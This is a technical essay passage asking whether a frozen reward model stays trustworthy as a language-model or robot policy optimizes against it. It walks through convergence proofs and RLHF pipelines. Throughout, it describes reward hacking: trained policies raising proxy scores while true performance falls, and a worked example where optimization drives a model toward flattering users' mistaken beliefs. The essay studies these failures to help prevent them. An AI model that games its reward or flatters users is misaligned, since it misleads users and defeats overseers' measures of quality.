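# Can a Fixed Critic Stay Trustworthy When a Learned Actor Optimizes Against It?

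## Actors, critics and reward models: what is learned and what is fixed

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and learns to favour those that lead to higher numerical reward. Many of its methods split the learner into an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how good those actions were, so that the actor can improve before the final outcome is known. In the classical arrangement, both parts learn together, and the critic's estimates change as the actor's behaviour changes.

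Training chatbots, and increasingly robots, also involves a reward model. Designers who cannot write down the reward they want train a model to predict it, usually from human comparisons, and then hold that model fixed while the actor trains against it. Like a critic, the reward model scores what the actor does, and the actor changes to score higher, but the reward model no longer learns from the actor. Whether it stays trustworthy as the actor optimizes against it depends on what it replaces and on what "trustworthy" means.

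### Policies, returns and the policy gradient

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each step $t$ the system is in a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r_t$. The next state depends only on the current state and action:

$$s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

For a robot, the state might be a camera image and the positions of the robot's joints, and the action might be a motor command. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applies the same scheme to a language model. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). The transition is trivial because it only adds the token to the text.

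A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, written $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable parameters, usually the weights of a neural network. "Actor" and "policy" name the same object. What the actor tries to make large is the discounted return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

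With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives in two steps is worth 0.81 now. Language-model training usually sets $\gamma$ to 1, since every answer ends and there is no reason to prefer early tokens.

The policy gradient is the rule for changing $\theta$ so that the expected return $J(\theta)$ goes up:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A(s_t, a_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

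The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes the chosen action more likely. The factor $A$, the advantage, is the expected return after taking that action minus the average return from that state. The update therefore raises the probability of actions with above-average expected returns and lowers the probability of the others. Subtracting the average makes the gradient estimate much less noisy without changing its expected value. This is because the action probabilities in a state sum to 1, so a term that is the same for every action contributes zero to the expected gradient.

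The environment's dynamics do not appear in the formula because they do not depend on $\theta$. The actor learns what is good or bad only through $A$, and two different components can introduce errors into it.

### Two different things called a critic

The critic of actor-critic theory is a value critic: a function $V_\phi(s)$ that estimates the return the current policy will collect from state $s$. It turns a single step, from state $s$ to state $s'$ with reward $r$, into an estimate of the advantage. That estimate, known as the temporal-difference error, is what the step turned out to be worth less what the critic had expected:

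$$\delta = \big(r + \gamma V_\phi(s')\big) - V_\phi(s)$$

Suppose the value critic assigns 0.5 to a half-written answer. The actor adds a sentence, receives no reward yet, and the critic assigns 0.9 to the longer text. With $\gamma$ at 1, the temporal-difference error is 0 + 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The sentence turned out better than expected, so the update makes it more likely. This error would equal the advantage on average if $V_\phi$ were exact, but in practice $V_\phi$ is only approximate, and its mistakes bias the actor's update.

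Training tends to correct those mistakes, because it fits the value critic, typically by least squares, to the returns that the current policy actually receives. If the critic overrates a state, the actor goes there and collects less than the estimate, and the next fit lowers the estimate. The convergence proofs cover how fast this correction must run relative to the actor. A value critic, as defined here, can be wrong about how much reward is coming, but it does not determine what counts as reward.

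A reward model is a learned function $\hat r$ that stands in for $r$ itself, so the returns are computed from its output. If it overrates an action, the actor takes that action and receives the inflated score, and nothing in the actor's experience reveals the error. Only a new judgment from outside, such as a human evaluating the actor's current behavior, could reveal it.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the original deep-learning version of the idea, kept refitting the reward model to fresh human judgments while the agent trained. People chose between pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's current behaviour. The Atari experiments used an actor-critic algorithm, so a value critic was learning alongside the reward model. The paper reports that collecting feedback online kept the agent from exploiting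 weaknesses in the learned reward.

In current practice, the reward model often stays fixed while the language model trains against it. In *EnGRICH* (2026), a study of reward models trained with human critiques, language models train for 100 steps against frozen reward models. The optimizer is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which has no value critic. It samples several answers to the same prompt, scores each one, and computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Such methods are often called "critic-free", which is accurate about the value critic but misleading about the judge, because something still scores the answers. When a frozen reward model does the scoring, dropping the value critic leaves only a critic that doesn't learn during training.

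### Training from human feedback with both present

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, established the familiar form of the RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) pipeline. The pipeline started with a pretrained language model and fine-tuned it on answers that hired labelers wrote for about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model served as the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

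Next came the reward model. For 33,000 prompts, labelers ranked between four and nine answers each, and every ranking broke down into pairs. The fit used the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, which ties the chance that a person prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ on prompt $x$ to the difference of their scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(\hat r(x, y_w) - \hat r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

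A gap of 1 means that people choose the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means they do so about 95% of the time. Training picks the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. The formula uses only differences between scores, so comparisons cannot determine their absolute level, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) stress in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. InstructGPT's developers shifted the scores so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged 0. The data were also noisy, with labelers agreeing with one another on about 73% of comparisons.

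In the last stage the actor started as a copy of the reference policy and trained on 31,000 further prompts to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference policy. KL divergence measures how differently the two policies distribute their probability, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the usual reason for the penalty, which is to keep the policy out of regions where the frozen reward model is unreliable.

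The reward model scores only finished answers, while the actor chooses tokens one at a time. The last token therefore receives the whole score, and a penalty of $\beta \log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ is subtracted at every token, including the last. The value critic spreads credit back to earlier tokens by predicting, from a partial answer, the reward still to come under the current policy.

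InstructGPT's value critic began as a copy of the reward model, and this became common. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) does the same, and *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) adds some pre-training of the copy before the actor starts training. The value critic and the reward model are easy to confuse partly because they can start from the same weights and each has a head that outputs a single number. From the first update on, the value critic is trained to predict the actor's returns while the reward model stays fixed.

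| Component | Role | What its parameters come from | Changes while the actor trains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Writes the answer | Policy gradient on learned reward minus penalty | Yes |
| Value critic | Predicts reward still to come | Returns of the current actor | Yes |
| Reward model | Scores the finished answer | Human comparisons gathered beforehand | No |
| Reference policy | Anchors the penalty | Human demonstrations | No |

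Two of the four components, the reward model and the reference policy, are frozen, but only the reward model is a fixed critic. The reference policy isn't used to judge quality, but it provides a fixed point for measuring how far the actor has moved. PPO (proximal policy optimization), the algorithm InstructGPT used, also limits the actor's movement, by removing the incentive to change an action's probability much in any single update. But it measures that change from a recent copy of the actor, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) points out that it refreshes the copy at every iteration. Small changes can therefore add up to a large one, and only the penalty for diverging from the reference policy applies to the total change.

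"Frozen" here means fixed for the length of one training run. The InstructGPT paper notes that one can collect new comparisons on the improved policy, retrain the reward model and repeat the process, though most of the paper's own comparisons came from supervised models rather than models trained against the reward.

### Three senses of "trustworthy"

A developer who trusts a reward model might believe that its scores are accurate, that raising the score is safe, or that the training run will leave the system no worse than before, and the literature formalizes each of these beliefs.

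A reward model's accuracy depends on which policy produced the outputs it scores. The usual measure is ranking accuracy, which *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) defines as the share of test examples in which the truly preferred answer gets the highest learned score. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses the correlation between learned and true reward over the states and actions that a starting policy visits. An actor's outputs keep changing during training, so accuracy measured at the start can go out of date even if the reward model stays the same.

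Agreement in direction is a much stronger demand. It requires that whenever one policy has a higher expected learned reward than another, its expected true reward is not lower. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a learned reward with this property unhackable. Their example is a robot that may clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1. A learned reward that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen passes if the robot's policies are deterministic, because any difference in learned reward is then at least 1, and the kitchen can offset at most 1. A reward that counts only the attic fails, since it scores cleaning the attic alone higher than cleaning the other two rooms.

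Even the passing case fails once the policy can randomize. Switching from always cleaning the kitchen to cleaning the attic half the time raises the learned reward from 0 to 0.5 but lowers the true reward from 1 to 0.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies, the property holds only if the two rewards rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. Neural-network policies are stochastic, so a reward model fitted to noisy comparisons will almost never fully have this property.

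The outcome standard is weaker, requiring only that the policy at the end of training have at least as much true reward as the policy at the start. Laidlaw and colleagues use this threshold to define reward hacking, which occurs when a policy optimized for a correlated proxy ends with less true reward than the base policy. In one of their simulations, a few autonomous cars help to regulate traffic. The proxy is average speed, which correlates with short commutes under ordinary driving. When optimized without restraint, the cars blocked the on-ramps to keep highway traffic moving, and the true reward fell from about −2,280 to about −57,380.

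If direction holds and the run raises the learned reward, a good outcome follows. Accuracy guarantees neither direction nor a good outcome. Shang and colleagues trained four small language models against 13 reward models and tested how well ranking accuracy predicted the gain in true reward, using a separate reward model as a stand-in for true reward. The correlation stayed below 0.4, even for versions of the accuracy measure designed to ignore harmless mistakes, and in some settings it was negative. Accuracy is more predictive when the policy doesn't change. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that its benchmark scores strongly predicted performance in best-of-N sampling, where an unchanged model generates several answers and the highest-scoring one is kept. For training, results also depended on whether the policy and the reward model came from the same family of models.

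An inaccurate reward model can still guide the actor well. A reward model that returned ten times the true reward plus seven would give the wrong value for almost every answer, but it would still lead the actor to the answers with the highest true reward. Shang and colleagues construct cases where misranking a mediocre answer speeds up learning, because the actor no longer gets stuck on it.

An actor can exploit a learned reward early in training, raising it while the true reward falls. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model with GRPO against a learned proxy reward. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 0.500 to 0.333. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger test of 320 questions had fallen by 0.43, with 141 answers changing from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right.

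In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a robot policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a frozen model that scores camera images. On the starting policy's attempts, a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But most of those failures were attempts that got nowhere. Against failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer, a success scored higher only 54% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9.

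Whether that run was trustworthy depends on what the true reward counts. If it counts only successes, the score and the true reward both rose. If opening the wrong drawer is penalized as much as opening the right one is rewarded, the net change is about −0.7 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Training on the simulator's own record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures roughly unchanged, so the extra errors came from the reward model, not the task.

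### A three-answer example

We can compute all of this exactly in a very small case. A user states a mistaken belief to a language model. The model can give an ordinary answer that is noncommittal, a good answer that corrects the mistake, or a flattering answer that warmly endorses it.

| Answer | Probability under the reference policy | True reward | Learned reward | Critic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
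| Ordinary | 0.900 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.099 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Flattering | 0.001 | −5 | 3 | 8 |

Critic error is learned reward minus true reward. The reward model is exactly right about 999 answers in 1,000, and its one mistake is realistic. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows how labelers' bias towards answers that affirm the user's stance becomes a learned reward that favours agreement over correctness. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, scores of 3 for the flattering answer and 1 for the good one correspond to labelers picking the flattering answer about 88% of the time.

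This reward model does very well on the usual tests. To measure its ranking accuracy, we can draw pairs of answers from the reference policy and keep those whose two answers differ in type. Pairs of an ordinary and a good answer have probability proportional to 0.900 × 0.099 = 0.0891, and the model ranks them correctly. It misranks ordinary against flattering (0.0009) and good against flattering (0.000099), so its accuracy is 0.0891 / 0.090099, or about 98.9%. A modest test set might show no errors, since 300 answers drawn from the reference policy contain no flattering one about 74% of the time.

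Correlation is a stricter measure because it gives larger errors more weight. Under the reference policy, the true reward has mean 0.094 and standard deviation 0.339, the learned reward has mean 0.102 and standard deviation 0.312, and their covariance is 0.0744. The correlation is therefore 0.0744 / (0.339 × 0.312), or about 0.70. Without the flattering answer, it would be 1. Still, 0.70 is a strong correlation, well above zero, the threshold that Laidlaw and colleagues set for a reasonable proxy.

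The learned reward still fails the direction test, because raising it can lower the true reward. A policy that always gives the good answer scores 1 on both. If it flatters 5% of the time instead, the learned reward rises to 1.10 while the true reward drops to 0.70. That policy still passes the outcome test, since 0.70 is far above the reference policy's 0.094. The policy with the highest learned reward flatters every time and fails the outcome test, with a learned reward of 3 and a true reward of −5. Where an actual training run stops between these points depends on how hard it optimizes.

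A value critic trained on this reward model's scores would not reveal the model's errors as the policy is optimized. For the reference policy, its estimate would settle at 0.102, close to the true value of 0.094. For the policy that always flatters, it would settle at 3, which matches the reward model's scores exactly but is 8 higher than the true value.

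## What actor-critic convergence proofs require of the critic

Even a critic that learns alongside the actor is often wrong, and the actor acts on the critic's mistakes before the critic can correct them. Convergence proofs for actor-critic methods give conditions under which the corrections come soon enough. The proofs concern value critics, not reward models, but their conditions are explicit, so we can check which ones a frozen reward model breaks.

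### A fast critic and a slow actor

Konda and Tsitsiklis, in *On Actor-Critic Algorithms*, proved a convergence theorem on which much later work builds. Their system runs without end, so the actor's objective $J(\theta)$ is the average reward per step and not a discounted return. (They minimize costs, which only reverses the sign.) The critic estimates an action value $Q(s,a)$, which is how much more than the average the current policy will collect from now on if it takes action $a$ in state $s$. The estimate is a weighted sum of features, which are numerical descriptions of the state and action:

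$$Q_w(s,a) = \sum_j w_j f_j(s,a)$$

The critic learns by adjusting the weights $w$. Each step $k$ goes as follows:

1. The actor takes action $a_k$ in state $s_k$, receives reward $r_k$, arrives in state $s_{k+1}$ and picks its next action $a_{k+1}$.
2. The critic computes the temporal-difference error, $\delta_k = r_k - \eta_k + Q_w(s_{k+1},a_{k+1}) - Q_w(s_k,a_k)$, where $\eta_k$ is a running estimate of the average reward.
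3. The critic changes its weights: $w_{k+1} = w_k + \beta_k\, \delta_k\, z_k$.
4. The actor changes its parameters: $\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \alpha_k\, \Gamma(w_k)\, Q_{w_k}(s_{k+1},a_{k+1})\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{k+1} \mid s_{k+1})$.

The factor $\Gamma$ shrinks the actor's step when the critic's weights are large, so that wild estimates cannot move the actor far. The eligibility trace $z_k$ is a vector that records the features of recent states and actions, so that an unexpected reward can change the estimates for the earlier steps that led to it. TD($\lambda$) multiplies the trace by $\lambda$ at every step. TD(1) doesn't shrink the trace, but resets it to zero whenever the system returns to one designated state.

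The step sizes $\alpha_k$ for the actor and $\beta_k$ for the critic must satisfy

$$\sum_k \alpha_k = \sum_k \beta_k = \infty, \qquad \sum_k \alpha_k^2 < \infty, \quad \sum_k \beta_k^2 < \infty, \qquad \sum_k \left(\frac{\alpha_k}{\beta_k}\right)^d < \infty \ \text{ for some } d > 0$$

The infinite sums let both components move as far as necessary from a bad starting point. The finite sums of squares make the noise average out. The last condition makes the actor's steps shrink toward zero relative to the critic's, which is why the scheme is called "two-timescale". For example, $\beta_k = k^{-0.6}$ and $\alpha_k = k^{-0.9}$ meet all the conditions. The critic's step is then about 8 times the actor's at step 1,000 and about 63 times at step 1,000,000.

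Under these conditions, the theorem states that with a TD(1) critic, with probability 1,

$$\liminf_{k \to \infty} \|\nabla J(\theta_k)\| = 0$$

The theorem guarantees that the gradient comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often. With a TD($\lambda$) critic, it comes within any chosen tolerance $\epsilon$, provided $\lambda$ is close enough to 1. The gradient may grow again in between, and the theorem does not guarantee that $\theta$ converges. A zero gradient also does not imply a good policy, since it can occur at a poor local maximum.

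Konda and Tsitsiklis first treat the actor as fixed, in which case the critic's weights would converge to a target $w^*(\theta)$ that depends on the policy. When the actor is learning, it changes ever more slowly relative to the critic, so the gap between $w_k$ and $w^*(\theta_k)$ still goes to zero. They then show that a critic at its target gives the actor the true gradient, apart from a bias of at most $C(1-\lambda)$ for some constant $C$. This step requires features rich enough to express the directions in which the actor can change.

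It remains to add up the actor's progress. Over a long stretch of steps, $J$ rises by roughly

$$\sum_k \alpha_k \Big( \|\nabla J(\theta_k)\|^2 - C(1-\lambda)\,\|\nabla J(\theta_k)\| \Big)$$

plus errors that vanish. If the gradient stayed above some level greater than $C(1-\lambda)$, these gains would add up to infinity, because the $\alpha_k$ do. But the average reward cannot grow without limit, so the gradient must keep falling back to that level or below.

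### Why the critic has to keep up

Everything after the first step of the proof relies on the critic being close to a target that moves whenever the actor does. A one-dimensional version shows what "close" requires. Suppose the actor's updates move the target by $m$ per step, always in the same direction, and the critic closes a fraction $b$ of the gap per step. The gap $e$ then follows

$$e_{k+1} = (1-b)\,e_k + m$$

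and settles at $m/b$. If the target moves by 0.001 per step and the critic closes 1% of the gap, the critic ends up 0.1 behind. If it closes only 0.1% of the gap, it ends up 1 behind. If it closes none, the gap never settles. It grows by 0.001 at every step and reaches 10 after 10,000 steps.

The gap depends on how fast the actor changes relative to the critic, so the theorem restricts the ratio $\alpha_k/\beta_k$ and not just the actor's step size. Slowing the actor reduces the gap as long as the critic keeps updating. If the critic is frozen, a slower actor builds up the same error, only over a longer time.

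The condition $\sum_k \beta_k = \infty$ rules out freezing the critic. If training stops updating the critic after step 10,000, its step sizes have a finite sum. The sum is also finite if the updates continue but the step sizes shrink too quickly. With $\beta_k = 1/k^2$, for example, the step sizes add up to about 1.64, so the critic cannot reach a target that is far enough away.

### The critic's error after finitely many steps

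Konda and Tsitsiklis describe what happens in the limit, which no training run reaches. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *A Finite-Time Analysis of Two Time-Scale Actor-Critic Methods*, bounded the errors after $t$ steps. In their algorithm, the critic estimates state values and both components update once per step, with step sizes proportional to $t^{-\sigma}$ for the actor and $t^{-\nu}$ for the critic. The critic is the faster one, so $0 < \nu < \sigma < 1$. Its mean squared distance from the target, averaged over the run so far, is at most of order

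$$\frac{1}{t^{\,1-\nu}} \;+\; \frac{\log t}{t^{\,\nu}} \;+\; \frac{1}{t^{\,2(\sigma-\nu)}}$$

The first term comes from the critic's starting error, which fades sooner if the critic's steps stay large. The middle term comes from noise, because each update uses a single transition and consecutive transitions are similar. Large steps increase this noise by moving the critic too far in response to each sample. The last term comes from the actor's drift and is the square of the ratio of the actor's step size to the critic's, $t^{-(\sigma-\nu)}$, just as the squared gap in the one-dimensional example is $(m/b)^2$.

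A critic that takes larger steps tracks the actor better but is noisier. Wu and colleagues balance the two effects with $\sigma = 3/5$ and $\nu = 2/5$. Leaving out constants and the logarithm, the three terms are 0.001, 0.01 and 0.01 after 100,000 steps. The actor's bound includes the critic's error, and the squared gradient falls below $\epsilon$ after about $\epsilon^{-2.5}$ steps, so a tolerance ten times smaller takes about 316 times as many steps. *Non-asymptotic Convergence Analysis of Two Time-scale (Natural) Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Xu, Wang and Liang, 2020) independently reached the same order for discounted rewards, apart from logarithmic factors.

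Wu and colleagues include a term for the error that remains even with the best approximation to the value function that the critic's features allow. This term does not shrink, however long training runs. The remaining error can also change where the actor converges. Bhatnagar, Sutton and colleagues prove in *Incremental Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms* that their actor converges to a local maximum of the average reward plus a correction for the critic's remaining error. This point need not be a local maximum of the average reward itself.

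The derivation of the bound also shows what freezing does. Let $z_t = w_t - w^*(\theta_t)$ be the critic's error, with $w^*_t$ short for $w^*(\theta_t)$. Without the noise and the smaller terms, one step gives

$$\|z_{t+1}\|^2 \;\le\; (1 - 2c\,\beta_t)\,\|z_t\|^2 \;+\; 2\,\langle z_t,\; w^*_t - w^*_{t+1} \rangle$$

where $c > 0$ measures how strongly the data pull the critic towards its target. The factor $1 - 2c\beta_t$ shrinks the old error, and the other term adds the target's movement. To bound the average error, Wu and colleagues divide by $\beta_t$, which leaves the drift multiplied by $\alpha_t/\beta_t$. If $\beta_t = 0$, the shrinking factor becomes 1, the ratio is infinite, and nothing offsets the drift.

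A weaker bound does survive. Wu and colleagues prove that the target moves at most $L_*$ times as far as the actor's parameters. For a critic frozen at $w_0$, the triangle inequality then gives

$$\|w_0 - w^*(\theta_t)\| \;\le\; \|w_0 - w^*(\theta_0)\| + L_*\,\|\theta_t - \theta_0\|$$

A fixed critic's error is at most its starting error plus a multiple of the distance the actor has moved. The error may grow less than that, or even shrink if the actor happens to move towards a policy that the critic's old weights describe well. But further training no longer corrects the critic, and the only guarantee left comes from keeping the actor close to where it started.

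### Deep networks and guarantees for a single run

The critics in these analyses are linear in their weights, but practical critics are deep networks, and practitioners rarely let the ratio of the step sizes go to zero. In *Finite-Time Analysis of Actor-Critic Methods with Deep Neural Network Approximation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyze a deep critic with actor and critic step sizes in a fixed ratio, for continuous states and actions. Over $T$ steps, the average squared gradient falls as $T^{-1/2}$, apart from logarithmic factors and the network's approximation error. On a pendulum-balancing task, the measured exponent was −0.51, compared with −0.5 in theory.

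A fixed proportion works because the actor's average step shrinks along with its gradient, so the critic's target moves more slowly near a stationary point. Chen and colleagues therefore bound the errors of the actor, the critic and the average-reward estimate together. Their theory covers only linear critics, but in their experiments on HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, a linear critic led to an average final reward of 299 and the best neural critic to 2,250.

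The proof still assumes that the best critic weights change smoothly as the policy changes, and the algorithm confines the critic to a ball around its initial weights. The proof also assumes that every policy the actor might adopt keeps visiting every part of the state space. That assumption is hard to reconcile with language models. They give every possible text some probability, but most texts are far too unlikely ever to appear in a training run.

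A bound on an average also doesn't guarantee what happens in any single run. Panda and Bhatnagar (2026), in *A Concentration Bound for Two-Timescale Actor-Critic Algorithm*, show that, with high probability, the actor enters a region around the best parameters by some step $n_0$ and never leaves. Part of the region's radius shrinks like $n_0^{-1/4}$, so halving that part takes 16 times as many steps. This stronger guarantee assumes a linear critic and a strongly concave performance function, which has a single peak and curves down from it in every direction. The performance function of a neural-network policy generally isn't strongly concave, so the result is better evidence about the two-timescale mechanism than about any large model.

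In both algorithms, the actor observes the actual reward at every step and the critic never stops updating.

### Does the critic have to be the faster learner?

Konda and Tsitsiklis's convergence proof requires the critic to learn faster than the actor, but the result of Chen and colleagues shows that actor-critic methods in general do not need this to converge. According to *Optimal Sample Complexity for Single Time-Scale Actor-Critic with Momentum* (2026), a convergence proof for a single timescale has existed since 2009. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* therefore overstates the requirement when it says that convergence depends on a faster critic.

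In *Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?*, Bhatnagar, Borkar and Guin (2022) reversed the speeds by making the critic's steps vanishingly small compared with the actor's. They prove that this critic-actor algorithm still converges to a nearly optimal policy when the critic keeps a separate value for each state.

The reversed algorithm works because it imitates a different classical method. A fast critic and a slow actor approximate policy iteration, which evaluates a policy fully, improves it and evaluates it again. With a fast actor and a slow critic, the actor has time to find the best action according to the critic's current values, and the critic then moves a little towards the values those actions imply. This approximates value iteration, which repeatedly applies

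$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \Big( r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big)$$

Each full pass multiplies the largest error in $V$ by at most $\gamma$, so the values converge even though the actor optimizes against inaccurate values throughout the run.

Suppose an actor in state A can stop and collect 1, or continue to state B, where it collects 5 and the episode ends. With $\gamma = 0.9$, continuing is worth 4.5. The critic starts with $V(B) = 0$, so a fast actor soon learns to stop. If each update moves $V(B)$ 1% of the way towards 5, $V(B)$ is about 1.15 after 26 updates. Continuing now looks worth 1.03, so the actor switches to it. With a frozen critic, $V(B)$ would stay at 0 and the actor would keep stopping at A.

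The example only works if the critic keeps updating state B after the actor stops going there. Bhatnagar and colleagues therefore assume that the algorithm updates every state, and every action in it, in at least some fixed fraction of steps. They also keep the condition that the critic's step sizes have an infinite sum, so that even a slow critic can move as far as the evidence requires.

The error bound for critic-actor weakens quickly as the critic slows relative to the actor. In *Two-Timescale Critic-Actor for Average Reward MDPs with Function Approximation*, Panda and Bhatnagar (2024) extended the method to linear critics and proved finite-time bounds. With step sizes proportional to $t^{-0.5}$ for the actor and $t^{-0.51}$ for the critic, the critic's mean squared error is guaranteed to fall below $\epsilon$ after about $\epsilon^{-2.08}$ steps. But these speeds are almost equal. If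 the two step sizes start out the same, the critic's is only 13% smaller after a million steps. If we keep the actor's step size and put $t^{-0.7}$ into the bound for the critic's, the guaranteed error falls only like $t^{-0.1}$, which means about $\epsilon^{-10}$ steps. At $t^{-0.75}$ the bound stops shrinking. Their separate proof of convergence in the limit doesn't cover this case, because it requires the squares of both step sizes to have finite sums, and the squares of the actor's step sizes, proportional to $1/t$, do not. In tests on three small control tasks, critic-actor earned slightly more reward than the standard order.

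| Scheme | Critic's step size relative to the actor's | Error covered by the analysis | Steps to reach error $\epsilon$, up to logarithms and approximation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-timescale actor-critic (Wu and colleagues) | Grows without limit | Squared gradient | $\epsilon^{-2.5}$ |
| Single-timescale actor-critic (Chen and colleagues) | Fixed ratio | Squared gradient | $\epsilon^{-2}$ |
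| Critic-actor (Panda and Bhatnagar) | Shrinks towards zero | Squared critic error | $\epsilon^{-(2+\delta)}$ for any $\delta > 0$ |
| Frozen critic | Zero | None | No guarantee |

The survey's rule is therefore too strict. The critic can learn faster or slower than the actor, or at the same rate, as long as it keeps learning.

### Which premises a frozen reward model breaks

These proofs are about value critics, so they don't obviously apply to reward models. The two are most alike when we treat a whole answer as one action. The episode then ends after a single step, so there are no later rewards to predict and the action value is the reward itself. The reward model's score takes the place of $Q_w$ in the actor's update. Training a language model against a frozen reward model is then an actor-critic method with the critic's step size set to zero.

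The theorems assume that the critic tracks the current policy, learns from true rewards, and can represent what the actor's updates require.

The premise that the critic tracks the current policy also matters for an imperfect reward model. A value critic's target moves because future rewards depend on the policy, whereas the true reward of a given answer is the same whichever policy wrote it. A reward model that was right about every answer could therefore safely stay frozen. But an imperfect model has to accept larger errors on some answers to reduce errors on others, and the best balance depends on which answers the policy gives. Konda and Tsitsiklis's target also depends on the policy in this way, since for TD(1) it is a least-squares fit weighted by how often the current policy takes each action in each state.

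The three-answer example from the previous section makes this concrete. The true rewards were 0 for the ordinary answer, 1 for the good one and −5 for the flattering one. Suppose the reward model scores answers by a single feature, warmth, which is 0, 1 and 3 for the same three answers, multiplied by a weight $w$. If the training data happen to contain no flattering answers, the best fit to the true rewards is $w = 1$. This gives exactly the learned rewards of the earlier example: 0, 1 and 3. When the policy gives the good answer 90% of the time and the flattering one 10% of the time, the best fit becomes

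$$w = \frac{0.9 \cdot 1 \cdot 1 + 0.1 \cdot 3 \cdot (-5)}{0.9 \cdot 1^2 + 0.1 \cdot 3^2} = \frac{-0.6}{1.8} \approx -0.33$$

A refitted model would now score the flattering answer at −1, while the frozen one still scores it at 3. The target has changed sign even though the true rewards haven't changed, and the frozen model cannot update to match it.

The convergence proofs all take the reward as given. In Konda and Tsitsiklis's setting, it is a known function of state and action, and in the algorithm of Wu and colleagues, the system returns it at every step. Xu and colleagues have their critic run the current policy for a random number of steps and add up the rewards. None of their bounds contains a term for a mistaken reward. The approximation error measures how well the critic can represent a policy's value under the given reward, whether or not that reward is correct.

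A frozen reward model receives no true rewards while the actor trains, so it violates this premise too. Satisfying the first premise doesn't guarantee this one. In the original version of the example, the score of 3 came from labelers who preferred flattery. If we refit the warmth model to ratings with the same preference, the best weight is 1 under every policy that ever gives a warm answer. The model's score for flattery then stays 8 too high, even though the model keeps updating on the actor's current answers.

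**Representing what the actor needs.** A frozen reward model may well satisfy this premise, because a large network probably has some weights that would guide the actor correctly, even if training didn't find them. The warmth model has no such weights. At $w = -0.33$, it steers the actor away from flattery but also away from good answers, because the ordinary answer scores highest.

### What the theorem guarantees when a value critic learns too

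The value critic in the InstructGPT pipeline keeps learning, so it tracks the current policy. The theorem's conditions refer only to a reward function, and a frozen reward model is one, so we can replace $r$ with $\hat r$ throughout the proof. Freezing the reward model helps because the proof assumes a reward that doesn't change during training.

This is an idealization, because real runs are short, the networks are not linear, and the KL penalty makes the actor's total reward depend on its own parameters, which Konda and Tsitsiklis's setting does not allow. If all the conditions held, the theorem would guarantee that the gradient of $\hat J$, the expected learned reward, comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often. Replacing the value critic with GRPO's group averages wouldn't change this objective, because the averages come from the same scores.

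In the three-answer example, suppose an actor with one adjustable preference per answer follows the exact gradient of the learned reward, with no KL penalty. At first, it replaces ordinary answers with good ones, and the true reward rises close to 1. After that, it can raise the learned reward much further only by replacing good answers with flattering ones. The learned reward then climbs towards 3, its gradient goes to zero as the theorem guarantees, and the true reward falls towards −5.

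For any policy, the expected true reward is the expected learned reward less the expected critic error:

$$J(\theta) = \hat J(\theta) - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\hat r(y) - r(y)\big]$$

The convergence theorem covers only $\hat J$ and does not bound the expected critic error. Here that error grows from 0.008 under the reference policy towards 8, even though the reward model's parameters do not change.

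## Which critic errors mislead the actor

The actor uses only the gradient of the learned reward, not its level, so a critic can be badly wrong about many answers and still give the right gradient. The gradient can also point the wrong way even when the critic is almost always right.

### The gradient error

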